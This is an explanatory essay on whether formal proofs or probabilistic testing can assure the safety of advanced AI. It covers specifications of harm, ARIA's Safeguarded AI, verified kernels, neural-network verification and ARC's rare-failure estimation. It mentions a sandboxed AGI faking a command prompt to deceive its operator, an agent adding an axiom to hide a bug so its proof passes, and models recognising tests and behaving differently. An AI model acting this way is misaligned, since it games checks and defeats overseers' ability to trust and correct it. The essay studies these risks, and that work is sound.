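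Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a sharp fall in the work needed to produce proofs. That makes d easier to establish, but not e.

### A voltage limit and a persuasive message

Even with a perfect world model, somebody has to define the harm. For some harms this is easy. Let vᵢ(t) be the voltage at substation i at time t, divided by the voltage it is supposed to have. A reasonable specification is that, with probability at least 0.999999, every substation satisfies

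0.95 ≤ vᵢ(t) ≤ 1.05

throughout the day. Each symbol stands for something that engineers can measure, and they largely agree on what happens outside the limits. They still have to be careful that the requirement is about the voltage and not the meter's reading, or an AGI could satisfy it by interfering with the meter.

Dalrymple and colleagues also insist on a specification that can be fully met, because an AI told to maximize an unlimited quantity always has a reason to push further, while one that has to stay within limits can stop once it is within them.

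Suppose the AGI may also send messages to customers, asking them to use less electricity on cold evenings, and its operators want it never to manipulate anyone. "Your street is using more than usual tonight" may be useful information, but it may be manipulation if it is sent when a lonely customer is most anxious about what the neighbours think. No rule about the text alone can distinguish these two cases.

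The operators could instead forbid any message that changes a person's mind in a way the person would reject after calm reflection. To check this, the verifier needs a model of how each customer reasons and how they would have reasoned in circumstances that never occur. Or the operators could forbid messages that the AGI itself believes to be manipulative, but then they need a definition of manipulation and a reliable way to read the AGI's beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same dilemma for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, and add that people disagree about borderline cases of harm.

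One definition of harm, proposed as a starting point, assigns every outcome a value between 0 and 1 and sets a default value for what counts as normal in the situation. An action causes harm if its outcome is valued below the default and another action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose the default value of a customer's evening is 0.8. The AGI sends its message, the customer turns off the heating and falls ill, and the evening is worth 0.3 instead of the 0.8 it would have been worth without the message. The message therefore caused harm, which seems right. But if someone sets this customer's default at 0.2, the same message causes no harm, so much of the moral judgement goes into choosing the default.

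The definition also doesn't capture manipulation. If the AGI frightens a customer into insulating the house and the customer is later delighted with it, the outcome is worth 0.9 and, by this definition, nobody has been harmed. Many people would still object to the AGI's method. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that applying their definition to a complex world would be, "to put it mildly", a challenge.

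The obvious shortcut is a proxy, something measurable that usually accompanies the harm. For example, the operators might limit the share of customers who complain about a message. That could work well until the AGI starts choosing its messages by this measure, since it may learn to pressure customers who never complain. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to fail once it becomes a target, and the problem gets worse as the system gets better at planning.

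One could also train a neural network on human judgements and use it inside the specification. The top level would still be in formal logic, for example "the AGI sends no message that network N rates above 0.1 for manipulation", and a verifier may be able to prove this. The proof would cover only N's ratings, so whether N recognises manipulation, including kinds that no human has yet tried, would remain an empirical question.

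Today the operators can restrict the AGI to twelve approved messages and fixed sending times. Proving that it keeps to them would be straightforward. The restriction would remove most of the opportunity for manipulation, but also most of the benefit of talking to customers. Omohundro's permitted list of DNA sequences involves the same tradeoff. In both cases people judge a small set of actions in advance, and the proof shows that the AI stays within it.

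Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most other approaches also need some formal statement of what the AI should do. They expect AI to help with this, for example by finding situations in which two proposed specifications conflict, so that people can say which one they meant. This should help with requirements that people understand but have written down badly. It will help less with manipulation, because philosophers and ordinary people are still unsure what counts as manipulation.

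### What Safeguarded AI has tried

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, has put this approach into practice with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, directed first by Dalrymple and later by Ammann. In the revised plan from May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the original plan of early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. That success would then help build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified checkpoint, or "gatekeeper".

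The work began in mid-2024 and had three parts. Theorists and software developers would create languages and tools for world models, specifications and certificates. A machine-learning team would train AI systems to use them. Other teams would apply the results to physical-world tasks such as balancing an electricity grid. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams had received money for this third part, to develop quantitative safety guarantees.

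In November 2025 the programme cancelled the machine-learning part and moved its £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not, when applications were about to close, that no team would be selected.

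ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems, but let existing projects finish. The programme was originally meant to give users verified solutions to specific problems instead of open access to a powerful general chatbot. This would reduce the risk only if the public could not get dangerous general-purpose AI elsewhere, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that events had falsified that hypothesis. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

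This was a retreat from the programme's most ambitious goal, but ARIA's stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the politics of deployment. It didn't report that anyone had tried to model the grid and failed. Still, the descriptions are much easier to write in the new field, cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for projects in that field, limits its main claim to attacks that consist of sending bits through wires. If engineers can specify everything a program may do with those bits and prove that it does nothing else, such an attacker has nothing left to exploit. The claim excludes tricking employees, tampering with suppliers and physical side channels, such as a chip's power consumption. ARIA estimates that the attacks the claim covers account for 30–40% of the cost of all cyberattacks.

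Even here, ARIA warns in its call that a specification may be incomplete, that the threat model may leave out real attacks, and that assumptions about the trusted components may fail in use. Teams therefore work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent red team spends a week trying to break it, and in the last week everyone reviews the results and chooses a harder target.

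The tools are meant to cover more than software. Ammann wants a common language for systems that mix computer code, physical processes, random events and neural networks, and for models that leave some probabilities unspecified. The toolkit should also handle certificates like the score for the reservoir. An AI would find these scores by training, because nobody could write one by hand for a neural network that controls a power grid. In September 2026 ARIA's *Funded projects* listed some of the theory projects as closed and others as active.

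By early December 2026, the programme had mostly produced foundational work. ARIA highlighted a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains, which had interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising applications. The team was working with companies to build and test them. ARIA had also committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Its programme page did not yet describe any AI system operating in the physical world under a proved bound on harm. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann has left open whether to fund another round of applications before then.

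## What has been formally verified so far

Proofs about software are much more advanced than proofs about the physical world. Engineers have produced machine-checked proofs about software for decades, and in 2026 AI systems began writing them in bulk. Most of this work concerns the kind of software that might surround an AI model. A few projects check a model's outputs one at a time. Proofs about the models themselves have advanced much more slowly.

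### Two operating-system kernels

For years, people used seL4, a small operating-system kernel, to gauge how much work verification takes. A kernel is the part of an operating system that shares out memory and processor time and keeps programs from interfering with each other. In 2009, researchers at the Australian institute NICTA finished a proof that seL4's C code does only what an abstract description allows. The proof implies, for instance, that the kernel never writes past the end of a buffer and eventually finishes every request. The original proof assumed that the compiler, some assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. Later proofs removed the need to trust the compiler for some processors, and showed that seL4 can keep one program from reading another's data.

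Verifying the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for each line of C. CompCert, a verified C compiler, needed eight lines of proof for each line of code. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) attributes the scarcity of verified software to this extra work.

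Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe a much faster project in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. With the help of AI agents, they verified xv6, an MIT teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or 240 lines for each line of the kernel. The work took 102 days, including building the proof framework. Even if both of them worked on it every day, that is little more than half a person-year.

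The main theorem describes what a user will see. If the user types `echo hello world`, the computer can only print `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. This holds for every order in which eight processor cores, the disk and any number of power cuts can interact. A bug anywhere in the kernel that could change the reply would contradict the theorem. The proof starts from the finished machine code, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct.

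The theorem allows a kernel that never prints anything, much as the generator's specification allowed a program that always returned 0. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it does print. They haven't proved that one program can't read another's data. They also assume that the proof checker is correct and that a mathematical model of a computer with RISC-V processors is accurate. They tested the model against an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip. The project found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official RISC-V model, which was part of what had to be trusted.

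The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates how much labour the AI agents saved, because the seL4 team had to build many of its own tools, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich could start from an existing logic for concurrent programs and an existing model of the processor. The two projects also verified different properties. Still, it's hard to attribute a thirty-fold drop in labour to better tools alone.

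The xv6 project also bears directly on AGI because it includes a sandbox for unverified programs. The sandbox blocks the system calls for opening files, deleting them and stopping other programs. The theorem then implies that a program inside can change only the files it inherited access to. This holds for every program, including one far more intelligent than the kernel's developers. But the program can still write to the screen, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich note that it could print a fake command prompt. An AGI in this sandbox could therefore deceive its operator without contradicting the theorem. It could also try physical attacks that the hardware model leaves out, such as rowhammer.

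### 123 libraries and a messaging app

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem published proofs by Anthropic's model Claude about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code for other programs to reuse. The proofs build on fuzz testing, in which a computer runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already had small test programs that pass an input to a library. Claude proved that no input below a certain size can make these test programs crash.

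EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, of which there are more than 10 to the power of 160 million. They do so without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code).

Rice's theorem did not prevent these proofs, because each one concerns a particular program and Claude could repair a program before verifying it. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. If Claude had to repair a library, the proof applies only to the repaired version, and people may still be running the old one.

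These are fairly modest behaviour claims, since they don't require a library to do its job. The proofs, which total about 180 million lines, cover only the ways the test programs call each library, so an application that calls the same functions in another order gets no guarantee. The programs use a single thread and run on a modelled RISC-V computer with Linux, while most laptops and phones have other processors and so run different machine code. OpenNET adds that the proofs leave out dynamic linking, in which a program loads shared code as it starts or runs, and hardware that misbehaves.

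Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of the Signal messaging app's own code, again in its compiled form (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). These properties are closer to what users want. One is forward secrecy, which means that a thief who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. Another is that a conversation becomes secure again some time after a break-in ends. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proof covers a test binary for one-to-one conversations, not the whole Signal library.

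The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. People have to trust another 26,000 or so lines of specifications and definitions of what each machine instruction does, which is three times the length of seL4's C code. Richer security claims need longer specifications, and a mistake in one of those lines could leave the theorem true but worthless.

Cryspen advertised its cryptographic library, libcrux, as formally verified, but part of the library's specification may have been wrong. Symbolic Software (2026), a consultancy and persistent critic of Cryspen, reported that this part computed a different function from the official standard. If so, a complete proof would have shown only that the code matched the wrong function. The developers had told the proof tool to accept that part without a complete proof, yet their status page listed it as verified. Symbolic Software also described a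 bug in a lower layer that made the library produce wrong outputs.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, responded in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that developers have to be precise about what their proofs guarantee, and the company began revising its documentation. If experts in a field with unusually careful engineers can get the specification of a well-defined standard wrong, it's hard to be optimistic about a specification of "harm".

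### Checking an AI's work one piece at a time

Nobody in these projects proved anything about Claude or Google's agents. This wasn't necessary, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is therefore an ideal task for language models, since it doesn't matter if they hallucinate.

This arrangement works best in pure mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof is 13 million lines long, but the statement it proves takes only one: no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. A mathematician can read that line, confirm that it means what it should, and ignore the rest.

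The checkpoint on the national grid would treat an AGI's plans the same way, although the proofs would also depend on a world model. For a program that sorts a list, the specification is short and the method works almost as well as it does for Fermat's Last Theorem. But each proof covers only the output it comes with, so the operators need a new proof for each new output.

### Following a range of inputs through a network

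Proving a property of the model itself would remove the need to check each output. This is hard because nobody chose a neural network's parameters by hand, so there is no design to reason from.

Take a network with two neurons. It receives two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, and starts a reserve generator whenever its output y is positive:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 - x2)
y  = h1 - h2 - 0.5
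```

If the readings are 2 and 1, then h₁ = 3, h₂ = 1 and y = 1.5, so the generator starts. Suppose each sensor may be wrong by up to 0.3. There are infinitely many possible pairs of readings, and the operators want to know whether any would leave the generator off.

Bound propagation answers this by following the whole range through the network at once. Since x₁ lies between 1.7 and 2.3 and x₂ between 0.7 and 1.3, their sum lies between 2.4 and 3.6 and their difference between 0.4 and 1.6. Both ranges are positive, so h₁ and h₂ have the same limits. The smallest y could possibly be is therefore

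2.4 − 1.6 − 0.5 = 0.3.

This is above zero, so no error of up to 0.3 can change the decision.

If the sensors may be wrong by 0.6, the same calculation gives a lower limit of −0.9 and proves nothing. But y can't get that low, because the calculation combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, and the first requires x₁ = 1.4 while the second requires x₁ = 2.6.

A more careful method splits the problem according to whether the second neuron is active. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and

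y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.5,

which is at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 1.3. The generator starts in both cases.

| Largest error in each reading | Lowest y by simple bounds | Lowest y with two cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | −1.7 | −0.1 |

In the last row the danger is real. Readings of 2 and 0.2 give y = −0.1, and the generator stays off.

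*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues) describes the same tradeoff for networks in general. Incomplete methods, such as the simple bounds, are fast and never approve a network that violates the property, but they raise false alarms. Complete methods find either a proof or a counterexample, but they scale badly because if n neurons can each be active or inactive somewhere in the region, there may be 2ⁿ cases. Good tools use bounds to rule out most of these cases without examining them, but the worst case is still exponential.

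In an early success in 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved a safety property of neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. They proved that dozens of these networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, within a certain range of distances, and flying towards the unmanned aircraft. The proof covers every input that meets these conditions.

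Since 2020, researchers have compared verification tools in the yearly Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Dolcetti and colleagues write that its networks have between a few hundred and a few million parameters. The 2022 competition also included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but some of the test problems for it allowed only a few pixels to change. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. Few researchers have published on verifying transformers, the type of network behind those models, and even simple analyses of smaller networks can take days.

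Specifying what to verify may be a bigger obstacle than size. The property usually verified in this field is robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. Robustness is useful only alongside evidence that the original answer was right, since a classifier that labels every picture a cat is perfectly robust. It also requires a clear definition of a small change. For images, that can be a limit on how much each pixel may vary. But an operator who wants an AGI never to help with a cyberattack can't describe all requests for such help as small changes to one example.

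### Shorter proofs from better understanding

Bound propagation ignores what a network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability, by contrast, is the attempt to work out which algorithm a trained network uses. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues asked whether knowing that algorithm leads to a shorter proof that the network works.

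"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" describes small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, without any understanding of how it works. But with 20 numbers there would be about 10³⁶ inputs, which is too many to test.

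The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to, so the answer is right as long as the smaller numbers don't draw too much attention away from the largest. The proof only has to check the worst case for each combination of the largest number, the last number in the list and one competitor. There are 64³ of these combinations, or about 262,000, compared with 16.8 million possible inputs. The proof counts any answer it can't confirm as wrong, so the result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

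Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave better guarantees for proofs of a given length. Such proofs are therefore a rather strict test of how well researchers understand a network, because an explanation that leaves out something important will produce a weak guarantee.

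The shortest proofs still gave up a good deal of accuracy. To shorten a proof, researchers replace part of the network with a simple description plus a small error term. The errors have no apparent pattern and would mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all push towards the wrong answer. Each further step of the calculation loses more accuracy. Gross and colleagues identified this as a key obstacle, and it would presumably be far worse in a network with a hundred layers than in their one-layer network.

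Later work has extended the method to other small networks. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer network that does addition that wraps around, as on a clock face. They found a compact description of its layer of ordinary neurons, which the earlier proofs had not covered. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Their proof took 30% as long to run as exhaustive checking, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For the rest, either their explanation was incomplete or the bounds were too loose.

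Each of these networks performs a single mathematical task with a known right answer. The results make it plausible that someone who understood a large model well could prove something about it, but nobody yet understands one that well. Gross and co-author Rajashree Agrawal later worked on Anthropic and Theorem's proofs about libraries, whose code has a structure that people designed.

### Which costs have fallen

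AI has cut the labour of writing proofs once someone has stated the theorem and worked out a sensible plan. A proof with 240 lines for every line of code would have been impractical when people had to write it. It has also become practical to verify machine code directly, so engineers no longer have to trust the compiler, an assumption that used to take a lot of work to remove. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, October 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, the most common type of processor in servers.

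The plan still took expert work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's instructions to their agents were about three times as long as their paper. The agents were good at filling in proofs but bad at finding the right abstractions. When verifying the file system, for example, they reasoned about individual disk blocks until the researchers made them describe the file system in terms of files and directories. Several times, an agent spent days producing lemmas without getting closer to the goal, and the researchers had to discard the work, rethink what they were asking for, and restart with a more precise goal.

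One agent responded to a bug it hadn't noticed by changing the kernel's code and adding a new axiom that covered up the problem. An added axiom is dangerous because the checker accepts whatever follows from it. The project's build system lists every axiom the final theorem depends on, so anyone who reads the list can catch this. A system trying to get its proof accepted would have an incentive to do the same thing more subtly.

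Writing specifications has become the larger share of the work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* that now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. AI can also help with specifications. Kaashoek and Zeldovich sometimes gave an agent a rough specification they expected to fail, because seeing where the proof broke down showed them what they had overlooked.

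Models of existing programs need checking too. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used Claude to translate functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into a language for proofs. The resulting theorems are about the translation, so they tested whether each translated function behaves like the original on tens of thousands of inputs. These tests give probabilistic assurance that the theorems apply to the program people use. The work was still useful because it led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of which concern crashes or corrupted memory.

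Cheaper labour helps much less with neural networks, because the main obstacle is the length of the proof. If a verifier has to split a network into cases, and each extra uncertain neuron doubles the number of cases, a computer that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more such neurons in the same time. Results on small transformers suggest that an AI could do far better by discovering how the network works, but that is a different task from writing out a proof that someone has already planned.

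## Whether probabilistic assurance can take the place of proof

Nobody can yet prove much about the behaviour of a large neural network, so people who want to use one need other grounds for confidence in it. Many researchers expect this to remain true of AGI. They also think it matters less than advocates of proof suppose, because even a proof wouldn't make anyone certain.

### Doubt about the proof itself

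A theorem about the national grid depends on a world model, and only measurement can show whether the model fits the grid. Proofs about software alone can also mislead, as the error in the official RISC-V model showed. It is hard to say how often this happens. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that nobody was collecting evidence on how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, write of "the inevitability of uncertainty", since people can rarely be sure that a claim about safety is true.

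As in Yudkowsky's accounting, doubt about a proof's assumptions can easily outweigh the risk that the proof allows. If engineers are only 99% confident in the assumptions, even the strongest theorem can't bring their overall bound on the risk below 1%. The best argument for probabilistic assurance is that even advocates of proof rely on a judgement like this 99%. But tests also rest on assumptions, so the same limit applies to the confidence they provide. It still matters which kind of evidence can justify high confidence.

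People can reasonably board an aeroplane without proof that they will arrive, because their confidence is based on millions of earlier flights, including crashes that investigators learned from. The first AGI will have no such record, and people may not survive its worst failures to learn from them.

### Nine ways to improve the odds

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) wrote that they did not think anyone could guarantee a Friendly AGI, though they would love to be proven wrong. A proof would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also need a formal definition of Friendliness and, unless it held in every environment, a formal description of the physical world. They also found it implausible that people could be very sure how far more intelligent beings would behave. They aimed instead for systems "significantly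 more likely than not to be Friendly".

Several of their nine suggestions are about the AGI's mind and upbringing. Designers should give it the abilities that ethical judgement requires, a stable hierarchy of goals, and teaching suited to its stage of development. For example, it should learn to share before it is taught about justice. In their project, OpenCog, human players were to teach game characters by rewarding and reproaching them. People should also stay closely involved in the early stages of self-improvement and keep those stages fairly slow.

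Other suggestions are about the AGI's surroundings. Goertzel and Pitt wanted to link AGI closely to the "Global Brain", the collective intelligence of people and their networks, and to bring people with different views to a consensus. They also wanted a community of AGIs that support one another, and ethical theory that develops alongside the software. They wanted advanced AGI to arrive before there is so much technical infrastructure that developers with little interest in ethics can build it quickly by brute force.

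Some of this is sensible whatever one thinks about proofs. But Goertzel and Pitt say that the size of the nine measures' effect "seems impossible to estimate quantitatively". The measures might raise the chance of a Friendly AGI from 90% to 95%, or from 10% to 20%, and in the second case Goertzel and Pitt would miss their own target. They make a case for reducing the risk, which few advocates of proof would oppose, but they don't show how anyone could become confident enough to switch the AGI on.

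### How much a clean record can show

Testing does produce numbers. Suppose engineers run a system N times, independently and under the conditions in which they will use it, and it never fails. If p is the unknown chance of failure in one run, then the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN).

If the failure probability p is greater than 3/N, the chance of N clean runs in a row is less than e⁻³, or about 5%. The engineers can therefore give 3/N as an upper bound on p with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, for example, the bound is one in 100.

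Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many runs without a failure, but showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many. Critical equipment on civil aircraft may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours of operation without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. That is about 340,000 years, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

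Butler and Finelli, at NASA, made this point in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Littlewood and Strigini made it independently the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Butler and Finelli also looked at two ways to avoid so much testing.

The first is to extrapolate from the bugs engineers have already fixed. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to less than 0.001 with six removed. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough for a flight. The last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take hundreds of thousands of years.

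The second is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, a given pair will fail together about once in ten billion hours. Engineers could test each version separately and multiply the failure rates. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. If two versions instead fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it. AI models that check each other's work raise the same concern, since models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes.

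Suppose the grid AGI's operators want to be 95% confident that the chance of a catastrophe in 30 years of service is below 1%. They would need 300 periods of 30 years without a catastrophe, or 9,000 years of testing. They could run thousands of simulated grids at once, and Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computers had made very extensive simulated tests feasible. But the operators would then be relying on a world model again, and the main doubt would be whether they could trust the simulation and the program that marks each result as right or wrong.

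Butler and Finelli's argument is also a problem for advocates of proof. If nobody can measure such low failure rates, no experiment can show that formally verified programs achieve them. People therefore have to choose between the methods by reasoning about how each one works.

### Tests that differ from real use

The rule of three holds only if the tests are a fair sample of later use. Suppose the grid AGI makes a disastrous mistake whenever two particular substations are out for repair at the same time. If their repairs overlap once in ten million hours, a million hours of testing will probably show no failures. But if the maintenance department then starts taking both substations out on the first Monday of every month, the same AGI will cause a disaster within weeks.

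A system that can recognise tests is a harder problem. If it behaves well whenever it is being tested, even a billion clean tests provide no evidence of what it will do afterwards. In 2025, researchers found that leading language models could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, and some models wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. In some experiments, models misbehaved more often after researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this suspicion.

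People disagree about how much this distorts current tests. LessWrong.ru's *Новости LessWrong.com* (2026) carried a November post by a full-time developer of alignment tests, who thinks that frontier models are not very aware of being tested and that people misread other behaviour as awareness. That may be right about today's models, but operators couldn't assume it about an AGI. A proof from the code avoids the problem because it covers the system's behaviour both in and outside tests.

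### Interactive proofs

Random tests become far more powerful when a theorem shows that any fault must appear in a large share of them. For example, in Michael Rabin's test for whether a number n is prime, a computer picks a random number b and does a short calculation. If n is not prime, at least three quarters of the possible choices of b will reveal this. A number that isn't prime therefore passes k tests with probability at most 1/4ᵏ, which is less than one in 10³⁰ for 50 tests.

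An interactive proof applies this idea to a conversation in which a weak verifier asks random questions of a much more powerful prover, which may be lying. In *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, Carlson (2021) proposes using such conversations to check AGIs, because the verifier can be less capable than the prover.

In Carlson's simplest example, the verifier is colour-blind and the prover says that one of her wallets is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks him which is which. If he can't tell them apart, he has a 50% chance of being caught each time. After 100 rounds, his chance of having guessed correctly throughout is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. (She still has to assume that the wallets differ in nothing but colour. If one has a scratch, he could pass without seeing any colours.)

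Carlson would use a similar method to detect tampering with the rules that control an AGI. Suppose the approved rules never open the hospital's breaker, but a forged copy opens it if 30 conditions all hold. If each condition is equally likely to be true or false in a test, a random test has only a one-in-a-billion chance of meeting all 30.

The verifier can do much better with algebra. Let xᵢ be 1 if condition i holds and 0 if it doesn't. The approved rules always compute 0, while the forged rules compute

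x₁ × x₂ × … × x₃₀.

The verifier now replaces the xᵢ with random whole numbers from 0 to 100 and keeps only the remainder after dividing the product by 101. Because 101 is prime, the remainder is zero only if one of the chosen numbers is zero. The chance that all 30 numbers are nonzero is (100/101)³⁰, or about 74%, so one test will usually expose the forgery. The chance that 20 tests all miss it is below one in 500 billion.

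This method counts as a guarantee because it proves an upper bound on the probability of error. The verifier supplies the randomness, so the bound holds however clever the forger is. But the version Carlson describes works only for programs simple enough to check each condition at most once on any path, and large neural networks are not that simple.

Carlson also suggests sampling an AGI's possible behaviours at random and checking them against formal ethical rules. The error need not shrink in the same way here, because no theorem guarantees that three quarters of an unsafe AGI's behaviours, or even a millionth of them, will show that it is unsafe. If one behaviour in a billion is harmful, 100 samples will almost certainly miss it, and the operators can then only use the rule of three to bound the rate of harm. Carlson grants that at present people can't in general write ethical axioms precisely,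 and calls the methods "necessary but not sufficient" for human safety.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to estimate the probability of rare failures from a network's parameters instead of its test results. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes this as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification. ARC considers a full proof about a large network unrealistic, so it looks for heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason not to.

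Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If examining the network shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure this directly, while about three million runs are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities.

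Assuming independence also made the risk to the city with two power lines look a thousand times smaller than it was. ARC answers that if two events are related, there must be a structural reason, which someone can add to the argument to correct the estimate. That seems reasonable, but the estimate is then only as good as the explanation behind it. Unlike a proof of independence, a heuristic argument doesn't rule out a storm that nobody has thought of.

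ARC also says its estimators should never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose we estimate from a rough argument that a network's average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. A statistician would conclude that the average is close to 1. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, ARC would want the estimate to be 100/2ⁿ until someone finds a reason for the pattern. This strictness makes sense for a program that may behave differently when people aren't testing it, though it looks odd for an ordinary one.

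ARC conjectures that every network has a fairly short explanation that would let such an estimator do at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time. The explanation could be as long as the network and as hard for a person to read. The conjecture is not yet fully precise because ARC has not formally defined the kind of reasoning it wants to allow.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, made the idea work for networks with random parameters. In the simplest case, a neuron computes 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, and each input independently follows a standard bell curve. The sum then follows a standard bell curve too, so a formula gives the chance that it exceeds 6, about one in a billion, without running the neuron. Later layers distort the bell curve, so the method tracks averages, spreads and correlations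 from layer to layer, along with further corrections for the distortion.

They tested the method on networks with four layers and 256 neurons per layer, where the rare event was an output above a certain threshold. With the same amount of computation as the new method, sampling could run a network 5,695 times, so it is of little use for events much rarer than one in 5,695. For events 100 times rarer than that, the new method's typical error was below 30%. It continued to beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

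This is impressive, but random networks are an easy case. Trained networks have structure that the method doesn't account for, and the inputs of a real system don't follow a bell curve. The most elaborate version of the method also did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. Wu and colleagues' theorem bounds the average error over randomly chosen networks, so it provides no guarantee about any particular one.

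ARC plans to handle trained networks by watching the training and recording structure as it forms. Waiting until the end could be too late, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code except which outputs it gives for which inputs. If a finished network were scrambled like that, nobody could analyse it from its parameters.

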